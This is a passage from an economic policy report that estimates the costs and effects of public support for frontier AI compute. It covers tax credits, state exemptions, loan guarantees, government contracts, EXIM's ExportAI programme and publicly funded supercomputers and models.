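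Lautz and his colleagues assume that $65 billion of equipment would lose expensing in 2027. The lasting benefit of expensing is 2.6% of the equipment's price, or about $1.7 billion, much less than the $6.9 billion the Treasury would collect that year. The researchers work for the Tax Foundation and oppose the bill, which they say would discourage investment. But they expect the bill to shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run.

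The 35% chip credit should have a much larger effect. At the same elasticity, a 35% fall in user cost would raise investment by 21%. Companies that would have spent $100 billion on factories without the credit would spend $121 billion with it. The government would pay about $42 billion in credits for the extra $21 billion of factories, and about 83% of the investment would have happened anyway. The Congressional Research Service cites elasticities from 0.3 to 0.9, which put that share between 76% and 90%.

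That calculation extrapolates from the effects of much smaller tax changes, and it may undervalue the credit, whose main purpose is to change where companies build. A chip maker that already needs a new factory may be willing to build it in Arizona instead of Taiwan if the credit covers a third of the cost. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that wants to extend the credit, cites a forecast that the United States will have 28% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips by 2032, up from almost nothing in 2022. But grants, tariffs and the AI boom also encouraged companies to build there, so the forecast doesn't show how much the credit contributed. Cato thinks most of the factories would have been built anyway.

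If chip makers are already selling everything they can produce, a tax credit for data centres will mostly lead buyers to bid up the price of chips. Nvidia would then collect part of the subsidy, and developers would get less extra compute than the credit would have bought at the old prices.

### State sales-tax exemptions

American states compete for data centres mainly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. This relief also helps loss-making companies, because it lowers the price at purchase. In the year to June 2025, data centre operators in Virginia bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software and saved $1.94 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That saving of almost 6% is worth about twice as much as expensing in the server example. The operators reported these numbers, and nobody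 checked them independently.

Virginia expects data centre investment made in the two years to June 2025 to bring in $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years. The exemption cost $3.2 billion, so the state and its localities would be $2.1 billion better off, but only if the data centres would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Virginia assumes this is true of 90% of the investment, a figure from a 2019 review by the legislature's auditors.

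In 2022, Georgia borrowed the 90% figure from Virginia's review because it had too little data of its own. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, had data on 34 projects in Georgia and on data centres in all 50 states. They built a statistical model that accounted for competing exemptions in neighbouring states, and concluded that only 30% of the construction in Georgia was due to the exemption.

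Whether Virginia's exemption pays for itself depends on how much of the data centre investment would have come without it. If all of it had, Virginia would have collected the $5.3 billion and the $3.2 billion of sales tax, about $8.6 billion in total. If only 10% had, it would have collected $0.9 billion, less than the $2.1 billion it nets now. At Georgia's figure of 70%, it would have collected $6 billion, $3.9 billion more than it nets now. The exemption breaks even if about a quarter of the investment would have come anyway. Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the country, so its true share could be higher or lower than Georgia's.

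Georgia's tax exemption for data centres cost the state $474 million in revenue in the 2025 budget year, and Justice and Shepherd expect this to reach $867 million in 2030. The actual loss is smaller, because data centres that came only for the exemption would otherwise have paid Georgia nothing. Counting only the 70% that would have come anyway, and subtracting the $42 million in new tax revenue from the additional projects, gives a net cost of about $290 million for 2025. Justice and Shepherd also estimate that each dollar of lost revenue adds $2.86 to Georgia's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state had spent it. Most of the $2.86 comes from construction and ends once the data centres are built.

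Other evidence is closer to Georgia's new figure than to Virginia's. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026) cites a 2018 study by the Upjohn Institute, which examines employment policy. The study estimated that 75% to 98% of companies that received state and local incentives would have made the same choice without them.

Several states have begun to reconsider their tax breaks for data centres. In early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the governor of Illinois wanted to pause the breaks for two years and that Arizona's governor wanted to abolish her state's exemption. Washington State's lawmakers were considering ending the break for replacement equipment in old data centres but keeping it for new ones. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire* reported that Ohio's governor had halted the exemption for new projects.

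Virginia kept its tax exemption for data centres and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity they use. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) calls the new tax the first of its kind. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million. The tax runs for two years from July 2026 and can raise at most $600 million a year, less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025.

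Even Georgia's 30% is too high a measure of how much these exemptions help frontier AI. Many of the data centres that Georgia attracted would presumably have gone to another state, where they could have trained the same models. Georgia gains buildings and some jobs, but the exemptions add to the country's compute only when a project would not otherwise have gone ahead anywhere in the United States.

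## Loans, guarantees and government contracts

Unlike tax relief, a government loan provides the money at the start, and a guarantee leads private lenders to provide it. Both can make very large sums available with little public spending, because the government expects most borrowers to repay.

### A $10 billion guarantee

Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion to build compute for a frontier developer and repay it all after five years. Lenders consider the project risky and ask for 9% interest. If the government guarantees the loan, the lenders depend on the government's credit instead and accept 5%. The borrower's interest bill falls from $900 million to $500 million a year, which saves it $2 billion over the life of the loan.

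The government pays only if the borrower defaults. It then repays the lenders, takes over their claim and sells the collateral. With a 15% chance of default and 60% of the loan lost after the sale, the expected cost is $900 million, though the actual cost will be either nothing or $6 billion.

The borrower's $2 billion gain exceeds the guarantee's expected loss of $900 million mostly because the guarantee also transfers risk to taxpayers. Spread over five years, the expected loss accounts for only 1.8 of the four extra percentage points of interest that lenders were asking for each year. The rest was mostly their reward for bearing losses that would come in an AI slump, when their other investments would also be doing badly. With the guarantee, taxpayers would have to cover those losses during the same slump.

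A loss of 60% is realistic if the collateral is chips. Suppose the $10 billion pays for 80% of a $12.5 billion cluster, and the borrower repays $1 billion a year but defaults after three years, still owing $7 billion. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, the cluster is worth $5.3 billion. If a slump halves that value, the government recovers $2.6 billion and loses 62% of what it is owed. If the borrower had repaid $2 billion a year, the government would have lost about a third of the remaining debt. Industrial Info Resources' *DOE seeking loan applicants for US energy projects favored by Trump* reports that the Energy Department lends up to 80% of a project's cost for 30 years. Those terms suit a power station, but chips would be obsolete before most of the loan was repaid.

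### What the budget records

The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires American agencies to record the expected lifetime cost of a loan or guarantee when they make it. Officials forecast defaults, recoveries and fees, and convert them into today's money using the interest rate on government bonds. Congress must set aside that amount beforehand, or the borrower must pay it as a fee. The guarantee in the example therefore needs a budget of roughly $900 million, while a contract to buy $10 billion of compute would normally need $10 billion.

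This is much better than recording nothing until a borrower defaults, but its accuracy depends on the forecast. If officials put the chance of default at 5%, the recorded cost falls to $300 million. If that later proves too optimistic, the law provides the extra money without a new vote. Using the government bond rate also leaves out the premium that private lenders want for the risk of losses in a slump.

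The Energy Department's largest lending programme can support up to $250 billion of loans. According to Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History*, Congress added $1 billion in 2025 for the programme's expected losses and running costs. Unless borrowers paid the cost themselves, $1 billion would cover $250 billion of loans only if the average expected loss were 0.4%. Loans to regulated utilities can plausibly be that safe, because the utilities' customers repay the debt through electricity bills. Loans to AI developers, at an expected loss of 9%, would use up the budget more than twenty times as fast, so $1 billion would support only $11 billion of them.

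### Tesla and Solyndra

The Energy Department's best-known lending failure and success date from the same period. In 2009 it guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a Californian maker of solar panels, and in January 2010 it lent $465 million to Tesla. When Solyndra ran short of cash, the department agreed in early 2011 that investors who put in another $75 million would be repaid before taxpayers, a small example of the soft budget constraint. Solyndra went bankrupt that September, after drawing about $528 million of the loan, and taxpayers lost nearly all of it.

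Tesla repaid its loan in 2013, nine years early. The government got its money back with interest, and Tesla's shareholders kept the gain from the company's growth. The department held warrants to buy about 3 million shares at around $7.50 each, but the early repayment cancelled them. Tesla's shares then traded at about $90, so the warrants would have been worth roughly $250 million, almost half the Solyndra loss. If the government had bought the shares and kept them until the end of 2021, they would have been worth about $16 billion.

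A venture fund that had invested in both Tesla and Solyndra would have done very well, but a lender earns little from its successes. The Energy Department now charges three-eighths of a percentage point above the government's own borrowing rate, or about $1.7 million a year on a loan the size of Tesla's. Such payments would take 300 years to cover the loss on Solyndra. A public lender therefore has to avoid failures, and should turn down a new AI laboratory with an untested method.

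The Department of Energy's overall record is good by that standard. Its *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation* puts actual and expected losses at $1.03 billion, or 2% of the $52.8 billion it had paid out by June 2026. Solyndra accounts for about half of those losses. The department also claims to have improved the federal budget by $5.87 billion, but that figure is the interest it has received minus its losses, and leaves out what the Treasury paid to borrow the money. Borrowers still owe roughly $34 billion, so the losses could grow.

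### OpenAI's "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its compute. Dataquest's *Does OpenAI thinks the government need to backstop the future?* (2025) quotes her saying a guarantee could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let a project carry more debt.

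The second effect may matter more to a company that is short of equity. If lenders will finance 60% of a data centre, $5 billion from shareholders supports $12.5 billion of construction. If lenders will finance 80% with a guarantee, the same $5 billion supports $25 billion.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point (Dataconomy, *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal*, 2025). Sam Altman wrote the next day that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*, 2025). David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, and on 7 November unnamed officials told Bloomberg Government that the administration had no plans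 to consider a backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles". By her account, it had also asked in October for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president support industries important to national defence. Altman said that the only loan guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for American chip factories. A guarantee for a chip factory wouldn't make taxpayers liable for OpenAI's debts, but it would still benefit OpenAI if it made chips cheaper or easier to get.

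OpenAI has since obtained similar backing from a private company. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) describes guarantees of up to $105 billion that Nvidia agreed to in August 2026 for a data centre campus in Ohio.

### Federal loans for electricity

Since the dispute, the Energy Department has closed or announced about $58 billion of loans to power companies. The money pays for power stations and transmission lines, many of which will serve data centres, but none of it goes to a frontier developer.

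| Borrower | Amount | Purpose | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation (November 2025) | $1 billion | Restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island | Closed |
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power (February 2026) | $26.5 billion | Gas, nuclear, storage and grid projects | Closed |
| Utilities planning ten reactors (June 2026) | Up to $17.5 billion | Parts that take years to make | Sites not yet chosen |
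| AEP Texas (July 2026) | Up to $3.26 billion | Transmission lines | Closed |
| Constellation (October 2026) | Up to $5 billion | More output from existing reactors | Conditional |
| Alliant (October 2026) | About $5.1 billion | Power generation | Announced |

The largest loan goes to two subsidiaries of Southern Company, which expects to save over $300 million a year in interest, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026). The saving is equivalent to an interest rate about 1.1 percentage points lower, much less than the four points in the example, because a utility can already borrow cheaply.

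It is unclear how much of this counts as support for AI. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists the Southern loan as help for data centres, but the two utilities also serve millions of ordinary customers. AP's *Trump Administration Announces $17.5 Billion in Loans* (2026) reports that the ten new reactors should start producing power in the mid-2030s, so they won't help today's developers.

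The October loan to Constellation may not add much electricity. The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026) notes that Google and Amazon had already signed 20-year agreements supporting about 1,080 megawatts of new capacity. The Energy Department expects its loan to support roughly 1,100 megawatts. If the technology companies' contracts were enough for the work to go ahead, the loan mainly makes the work cheaper. Constellation's chief executive says the loan will help the company move faster and go further.

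Federal lenders have the legal authority to lend far more. Mondaq's *DOE’s New Strategic Plan Sets An Expansive Course For Energy Dominance Financing* puts the Energy Department's total lending authority at over $300 billion. The lending authority of the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital has grown from $984 million to over $210 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*. Their combined authority exceeds the $451.6 billion Anthropic owes for compute before the end of 2030. But most of it is reserved for energy and defence supply chains, and at an expected loss of 9%, lending $451.6 billion would need a budget of about $41 billion. The Pentagon office's latest batch of loans was much smaller. Setty (2026), in *DOD Inks $925M In Loans For US Defense Manufacturing*, reports $925 million of conditional commitments for battery materials, semiconductors,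 radar and drones.

Public lenders can pay out money in stages, as venture capitalists do. The Energy Department sets conditions before a loan closes and reviews the borrower's finances before each payment. Politics can also stop the payments. In January 2026 the department announced that it was restructuring, revising or eliminating more than $83 billion of loans and commitments from the Biden years. A developer planning a five-year data centre programme would have to allow for the possibility that an election during that time changes lending policy.

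### Government contracts as funding

A government can also support a developer by becoming its customer. A contract brings revenue without debt or dilution, and the government gets something it can use.

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It committed only about $2 million when it signed with OpenAI. Even the full $200 million would be 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 2% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. It would have paid for four days of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year.

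Civilian agencies initially paid almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the federal government a year's access for $1, in effect subsidising it, presumably in the hope of larger sales later.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, describe public contracts as a slow injection of cash that would protect AI companies if the market collapsed. Contracts of this size would not protect Anthropic or OpenAI for long, but they can matter far more to a young company. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station. A new AI laboratory with no revenue could benefit in the same way if it had something the government needed. But a large customer can also leave, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military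 uses of Claude showed.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In July 2020, the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of its Covid vaccine, but only if regulators authorised it. A government could promise to pay for a model that passed a set of tests. It would not have to choose the winner in advance, and it would pay nothing for models that failed.

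A developer needs the money before its model can be tested. If a government unconditionally promises to buy $2 billion of compute a year for five years, a lender that accepts 5% interest could advance about $8.7 billion against the promise. If payment depends on a model passing a test, the lender has to judge whether it will pass, and may advance very little. So the commitment finances the training run only if the government drops the strict conditions that protect taxpayers, which leaves taxpayers with much the same risk as a loan guarantee.

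American procurement rules also make such promises harder to borrow against. An agency normally can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided, and it can usually cancel a contract when its needs change, although it then owes compensation for work already done.

### ExportAI

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal agency that finances American exports, approved a programme called ExportAI on 21 May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* explains that the bank lends to foreign buyers, guarantees other lenders' loans to them, and insures exporters against non-payment. Under ExportAI, the bank will offer insurance and guarantees for medium-term deals for products such as cloud systems and cybersecurity tools. Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) reports that longer projects, such as foreign data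 centres, could receive direct loans.

Suppose a foreign company wants to buy $1 billion of American AI equipment and software. EXIM usually finances up to 85% of a contract, so the buyer pays $150 million and borrows $850 million. The American sellers receive the full $1 billion, and EXIM bears the loss if the buyer doesn't repay. If the order is mostly for chips, most of the money goes to Nvidia or one of its competitors. A frontier developer gets only what the buyer spends on its models.

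The programme therefore gives developers more customers, but no capital for their next training run. Its eventual size is also uncertain. EXIM (2026) mentioned "potentially billions" in financing but named no deals at the launch. The Commerce Department decides which AI exports qualify, and Alper and Nellis of Reuters report that the department must license sensitive chips before EXIM can finance them. Even $5 billion a year across the whole industry would be small compared with the $70.7 billion in compute payments Anthropic faces in the year to September 2027.

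### Does an implicit promise make borrowing cheaper?

Critics on both the left and the right suspect that the government has already implicitly promised to rescue AI companies. If lenders believe this, they will accept lower interest rates, and developers will receive a subsidy that does not appear in any budget. On $100 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower would save them $1 billion a year.

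Horowitz argues in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that the administration is closely tied to the industry, citing its part in Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer point to what they call covert bailouts, such as looser rules on data centre debt and a bill to speed up permits for energy projects. Both articles show that the government wants to help the industry. But faster permits would help healthy companies too, and wouldn't repay lenders after a default.

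Interest rates and the price of insuring debt are better evidence of whether lenders expect a rescue. A credit default swap pays the holder if a borrower defaults. The price for Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, reached a record 261 basis points on 8 October, or $261,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt, according to 凤凰网's *纳指跌至7月低点，白宫称AI不缺钱* (2026). Horowitz cites a Reuters report that the price for CoreWeave had risen to 1,314 basis points, or $1.3 million a year for the same cover, and that some of its bonds yielded nearly 18%. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would not charge so much.

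Lenders could still be counting on a government rescue to some extent. If default would cost them 60% of their money, Oracle's price is consistent with roughly a 4.4% chance of default each year. It is also consistent with an 8.7% chance each year that Oracle gets into serious trouble and a 50% chance that the government then saves it, so the price alone can't show whether lenders expect a rescue. Oracle and CoreWeave are also suppliers, and a government might rescue a frontier developer but let its suppliers fail.

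Researchers trying to measure an implicit promise would need to compare AI companies' borrowing costs with those of equally risky borrowers that nobody expects the government to save. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a similar comparison for American banks. It found that the largest banks had borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the 2008 crisis, but that this advantage had later shrunk or reversed. The comparison would be harder for frontier AI, because there are few developers and their competitors are not very similar to them. Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio are also evidence against an implicit promise, since lenders confident of a public rescue would have less use for them.

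Official denials such as Sacks's are weaker evidence, because officials can easily rule out a rescue before anyone needs one. In November 2026 the White House economist Kevin Hassett said that wealthy private companies were ready to step in if others got into trouble. But a government facing a collapse would have the same reason to pay as the funder in the earlier example who had already spent $100 million.

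Whether the government would pay for a bailout probably depends on who else would be hurt. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail, because failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. That is persuasive for a developer's shareholders, who could lose everything while another company took over its models and customers, but less so for its lenders. In *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, Dayen (2026) points out that private equity firms with large AI loans also own life insurers that hold risky debt. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders up to certain limits. Other insurers finance those funds, and many states let them deduct part of the cost from their taxes. This would protect pensioners without saving any AI company, but it could encourage insurers to lend to AI projects at interest rates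 that are too low, because their owners would not bear the whole loss.

Some Democrats want to rule out further aid. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft House resolution from October 2026. It would have Congress refuse extra money or special regulatory help to companies and lenders brought down by AI losses, and support the people harmed instead. The resolution's sponsors include Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees banks. Such a resolution would make a rescue more embarrassing, but it couldn't stop a later Congress from voting for one.

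## Public computing and publicly run laboratories

A government can also provide the computers, or employ researchers to train a model on them. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2021 interview in which Sam Altman said OpenAI had sought public funding before it created its for-profit arm, and had found no interest. Many governments are interested now, but they have built most of their computers for universities and small companies.

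### How governments buy and share out compute

The simplest way for a government to get compute is to buy a supercomputer. JUPITER, a German machine with 24,000 AI chips, cost about €500 million to build and run. The EU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest. If the chips ran continuously for five years, each chip-hour would cost a little under €0.50, far below the $2 rent that DeepSeek assumed. Idle time would raise that cost, and a private owner would charge more to earn a return on its capital, but public ownership can produce cheap compute.

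India rents its compute. Cloud companies offer chips to the IndiaAI Mission at agreed hourly prices, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for users it approves. The US government, Nvidia and Oracle are sharing the investment in Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

Academics usually pay nothing for public compute, so they ask for more than there is, and the operators have to ration it. Applicants describe a project, and reviewers decide how many chip-hours to award. European start-ups can apply through a "fast lane" for up to 50,000 chip-hours, worth about $100,000 at the rent DeepSeek assumed of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's final training run used 56 times as many chip-hours. Larger awards take longer to approve. India charges its users about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour, which discourages waste, although officials still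 decide who qualifies.

South Korea has come closest to funding AI the way venture capitalists do. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build domestic models and offered them chips, data and other help from a budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million). It planned to test their models every six months and drop the weakest. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model contained a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. It later added a start-up called Motif.

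South Korea's example shows that a government can select developers, release support in stages and stop helping a famous company. But South Korea selected partly for independence from foreign technology, which a venture capitalist would care little about. A private investor might well have told Naver to use more of Alibaba's work if that saved money.

### Public machines and private ones

The table lists some of the main machines and programmes. Their chips differ in speed, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

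| Programme | Chips | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany and the EU) | 24,000 | Researchers and some companies |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Five sites with over 100,000 each | Model developers and other companies |
| Solstice (United States, planned) | 100,000 | National laboratories and their partners |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000, rented | Start-ups, universities and public bodies |
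| South Korean public purchases (planned) | Up to 50,000 | Domestic model developers and researchers |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 6,128 | Researchers and companies |
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | 5,448 | Researchers and start-ups |

xAI's first data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025, more than eight times as many as JUPITER, and one developer controlled them all. By then, Amazon had installed nearly 500,000 of its own, slower chips for Anthropic.

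*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The exact shares are uncertain because they come from an Epoch AI dataset that covers only part of the world's machines. Most of the American capacity belongs to companies.

American public programmes are small for a country with so much compute. The National AI Research Resource pilot depends heavily on donations. In 2023 a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build the full version. That sum would pay for less than three months of Anthropic's research compute at its pace in the first half of 2026. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that its laboratories can train AI for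 fields such as fusion and materials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to work with the department on it, so it is more of a partner to the frontier developers than a competitor.

Other countries spend even less. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the IndiaAI budget at about $1.14 billion, enough for five weeks of Anthropic's research compute. Britain plans to expand its AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, twentyfold by 2030. Japan has subsidised compute for domestic developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a much larger plan to put about 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) over five years into a new company that would build a large domestic model.

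Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. At 40% of its chips' advertised speed, the public supercomputer JUPITER would complete about 10¹⁹ calculations a second and finish such a run in roughly 24 days if no one else used it. A run of 10²⁷ calculations, a modest guess for the next generation of models, would take more than three years.

One of the planned gigafactories could do that larger run in about four months if its chips were two and a half times as fast as JUPITER's. This supports Abecassis and colleagues' claim that pooled public machines could produce a frontier model in the next few years. But the final run uses less than half of a developer's research compute, and the gigafactories will also have other customers.

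The €20 billion ($23 billion) that the European Commission has announced for the gigafactories may not be enough either. A recent estimate by the policy researcher Anton Leicht for a similar project implies a cost of $92,000 to $100,000 for each chip installed in a secure data centre. At that price, half a million chips would cost $46 billion to $50 billion, about twice the announced sum. The Commission expects private investors to own and run the sites and to pay most of the cost, so the gigafactories still depend on private capital.

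### What publicly trained models have achieved

In 2022 over 1,000 researchers trained a model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, using a compute grant worth about €3 million. It was about the same size as GPT-3 and appeared two years later. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute did better in September 2023 with Falcon 180B, which briefly led a well-known ranking of downloadable models, although GPT-4 was already six months old. The institute trained Falcon 180B on machines rented from Amazon.

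The best-known recent example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so this run took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of GPT-4's total. It used about six million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million to rent at $2 an hour.

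Unlike the leading companies, the developers of Apertus published their training data and code as well as the model, so researchers can study how the data affected it. They left out websites whose owners had objected and included text in more than 1,000 languages. When they compared its general ability with that of Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024, Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, acknowledge that it also trails models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They support a non-profit service that gives people free access to Apertus through the web, but they think closing the gap will take much bolder action.

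Money explains only part of the gap. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with less than half the chip-hours used for the Swiss model Apertus, and got a much stronger model nine months earlier. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and an experienced team, and it didn't follow the same strict rules on data. A government that spent twice the Swiss budget would probably get a better model than Apertus, but not necessarily one as good as DeepSeek's.

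Tan and colleagues complain that governments have paid for many models that hardly anyone uses, including Sweden's GPT-SW3, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Salamandra. Public laboratories often have excellent supercomputers, but they lack risk capital and product developers, move slowly, and worry a lot about copyright claims. These are partly weaknesses of selection and oversight, which a larger computer wouldn't fix. But a research model can succeed with few users. Apertus may be worth $12 million if it helps researchers in a hundred universities, even if almost no one chats with it.

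### An Airbus for AI

In the late 1960s, several European governments concluded that no European company could compete alone with American aircraft makers. They combined their aircraft industries in a consortium, Airbus. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) notes that Airbus is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer.

Tan and colleagues want countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain to combine their AI efforts. Each would choose a national member of a "Public AI Company", either a business such as Mistral or a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The members would share computers, train large base models together and sell access to them as a single product. Each member would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly planes that Airbus builds.

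The company would start with a small experiment in which ten people spend three months building a first product from existing open models, using 100,000 chip-hours at a cost of about $150,000. Tan and colleagues advise against beginning with a $2 billion frontier model because there are already plenty of good free ones. Starting small is sensible, but the experiment would use less than 4% of the chip-hours in DeepSeek's final run. It could show whether the members work well together and whether anyone wants the product, but very little about whether they can train a frontier model, which is the most expensive thing to test.

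Tan and colleagues know that multinational projects often go badly. ITER, the international fusion reactor, and Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, both had long delays and disputes over money. Infighting hurt Gaia-X, a European cloud project. They therefore want to begin with four laboratories instead of twenty, avoid permanent national quotas, and plan in advance how to close the company if it misses its milestones. The closure plan would help against the soft budget constraint, but governments would have to enforce it against their own national champions.

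Airbus also had more time than an AI laboratory would have. European governments lent it much of the cost of developing new aircraft and took repayment from later sales. Airbus delivered its first plane in 1974 and didn't overtake Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003. A successful airliner can sell for thirty years, so even a late entrant can recover its costs, but an AI model can lose most of its commercial value within a year or two.

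### An allied public-private partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much larger, US-led project. The US government, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and companies such as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI would pay for shared computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The clusters would be in the United States, and its government would make most of the final decisions. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers in return for access.

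Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter, for which American allies paid part of the development cost and got access according to their contribution. He puts the initial research and development cost at $400 billion, but that is closer to the cost of developing the aircraft and buying about 2,500 of them. He notes the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would grow in steps. Its members would first promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because companies would already have ordered the current one. They would build a cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger cluster one or two years later, and so on. After several successes, the partnership could get priority for the newest chips, which would encourage private developers to join it. The members could stop after any step, much as a venture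 capitalist can decline to fund a company's next round.

Belfield's estimates show how quickly costs would rise with each generation of models. They are in 2023 dollars, and the figures from GPT-5 onwards are predictions he made in September 2024. The GPT labels stand for generations of models across the industry, and OpenAI's own releases haven't followed these dates. An H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022.

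| Generation | One training run | The cluster for it | Size in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million | Hundreds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $1–10 million | $10–100 million | 1,000 |
| GPT-4 (2022) | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion | 10,000 |
| GPT-5 (2025?) | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion | 100,000 |
| GPT-6 (2028?) | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | 1 million |
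| GPT-7 (2030?) | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | 10–30 million |
| GPT-8 (after 2030) | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion | 100 million |

The GPT-5 row has held up well so far. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 falls in the middle of that row's range. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, and both figures fit the GPT-6 row. The last two rows extrapolate the trend, and Belfield says there would be much less reason for his proposals if progress stopped depending on ever larger machines.

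He probably also underestimates how much electricity the GPT-7 cluster would need. His estimate of 3 to 8 gigawatts works out to 300 watts or less per chip, although he notes that an H100 can draw up to 700. At the one kilowatt per chip he assumes for GPT-6, the cluster would need 10 to 30 gigawatts.

Belfield doesn't expect public money to replace private money. Nationalising the leading companies at market prices would cost trillions, and the companies are already willing to invest on a large scale, so he thinks Washington would rather bring their investment into the project. He prefers the partnership to a private or purely national project, mainly on grounds of legitimacy, safety and peace, but he ranks it as the least feasible of the three.

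### Could a state pay?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used research compute at a rate of about $12 billion a year. Its largest contracts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. That estimate looks reasonable, since the payments due under all its commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. The table compares these sums with the costs of public programmes in 2026 dollars. The figures for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon landings are updated from a comparison by the Congressional Research Service.

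| | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research compute | – | $12 billion |
| Anthropic's largest contracts | – | $103 billion |
| Manhattan Project (1942–46) | $34 billion | $7 billion on average |
| Apollo (1960–73) | $150 billion | $11 billion on average |
| All US federal research and development | – | About $200 billion |
| EU gigafactory fund | $23 billion | Spread over several years |

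One company already spends more per year on research compute than the Manhattan Project or Apollo cost in an average year, and more than the entire budget of the National Science Foundation, which is about $9 billion. Anthropic's contracts, at $103 billion a year, would exceed the total cost of Apollo in less than 18 months and the EU's gigafactory fund in less than three months.

However, the American economy is far larger than it was in the 1940s or 1960s. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of national output in their most expensive year. The same share today would be almost $130 billion, enough to cover the $103 billion. The United States could therefore afford a frontier developer's compute if it gave AI the priority it once gave the Apollo program.

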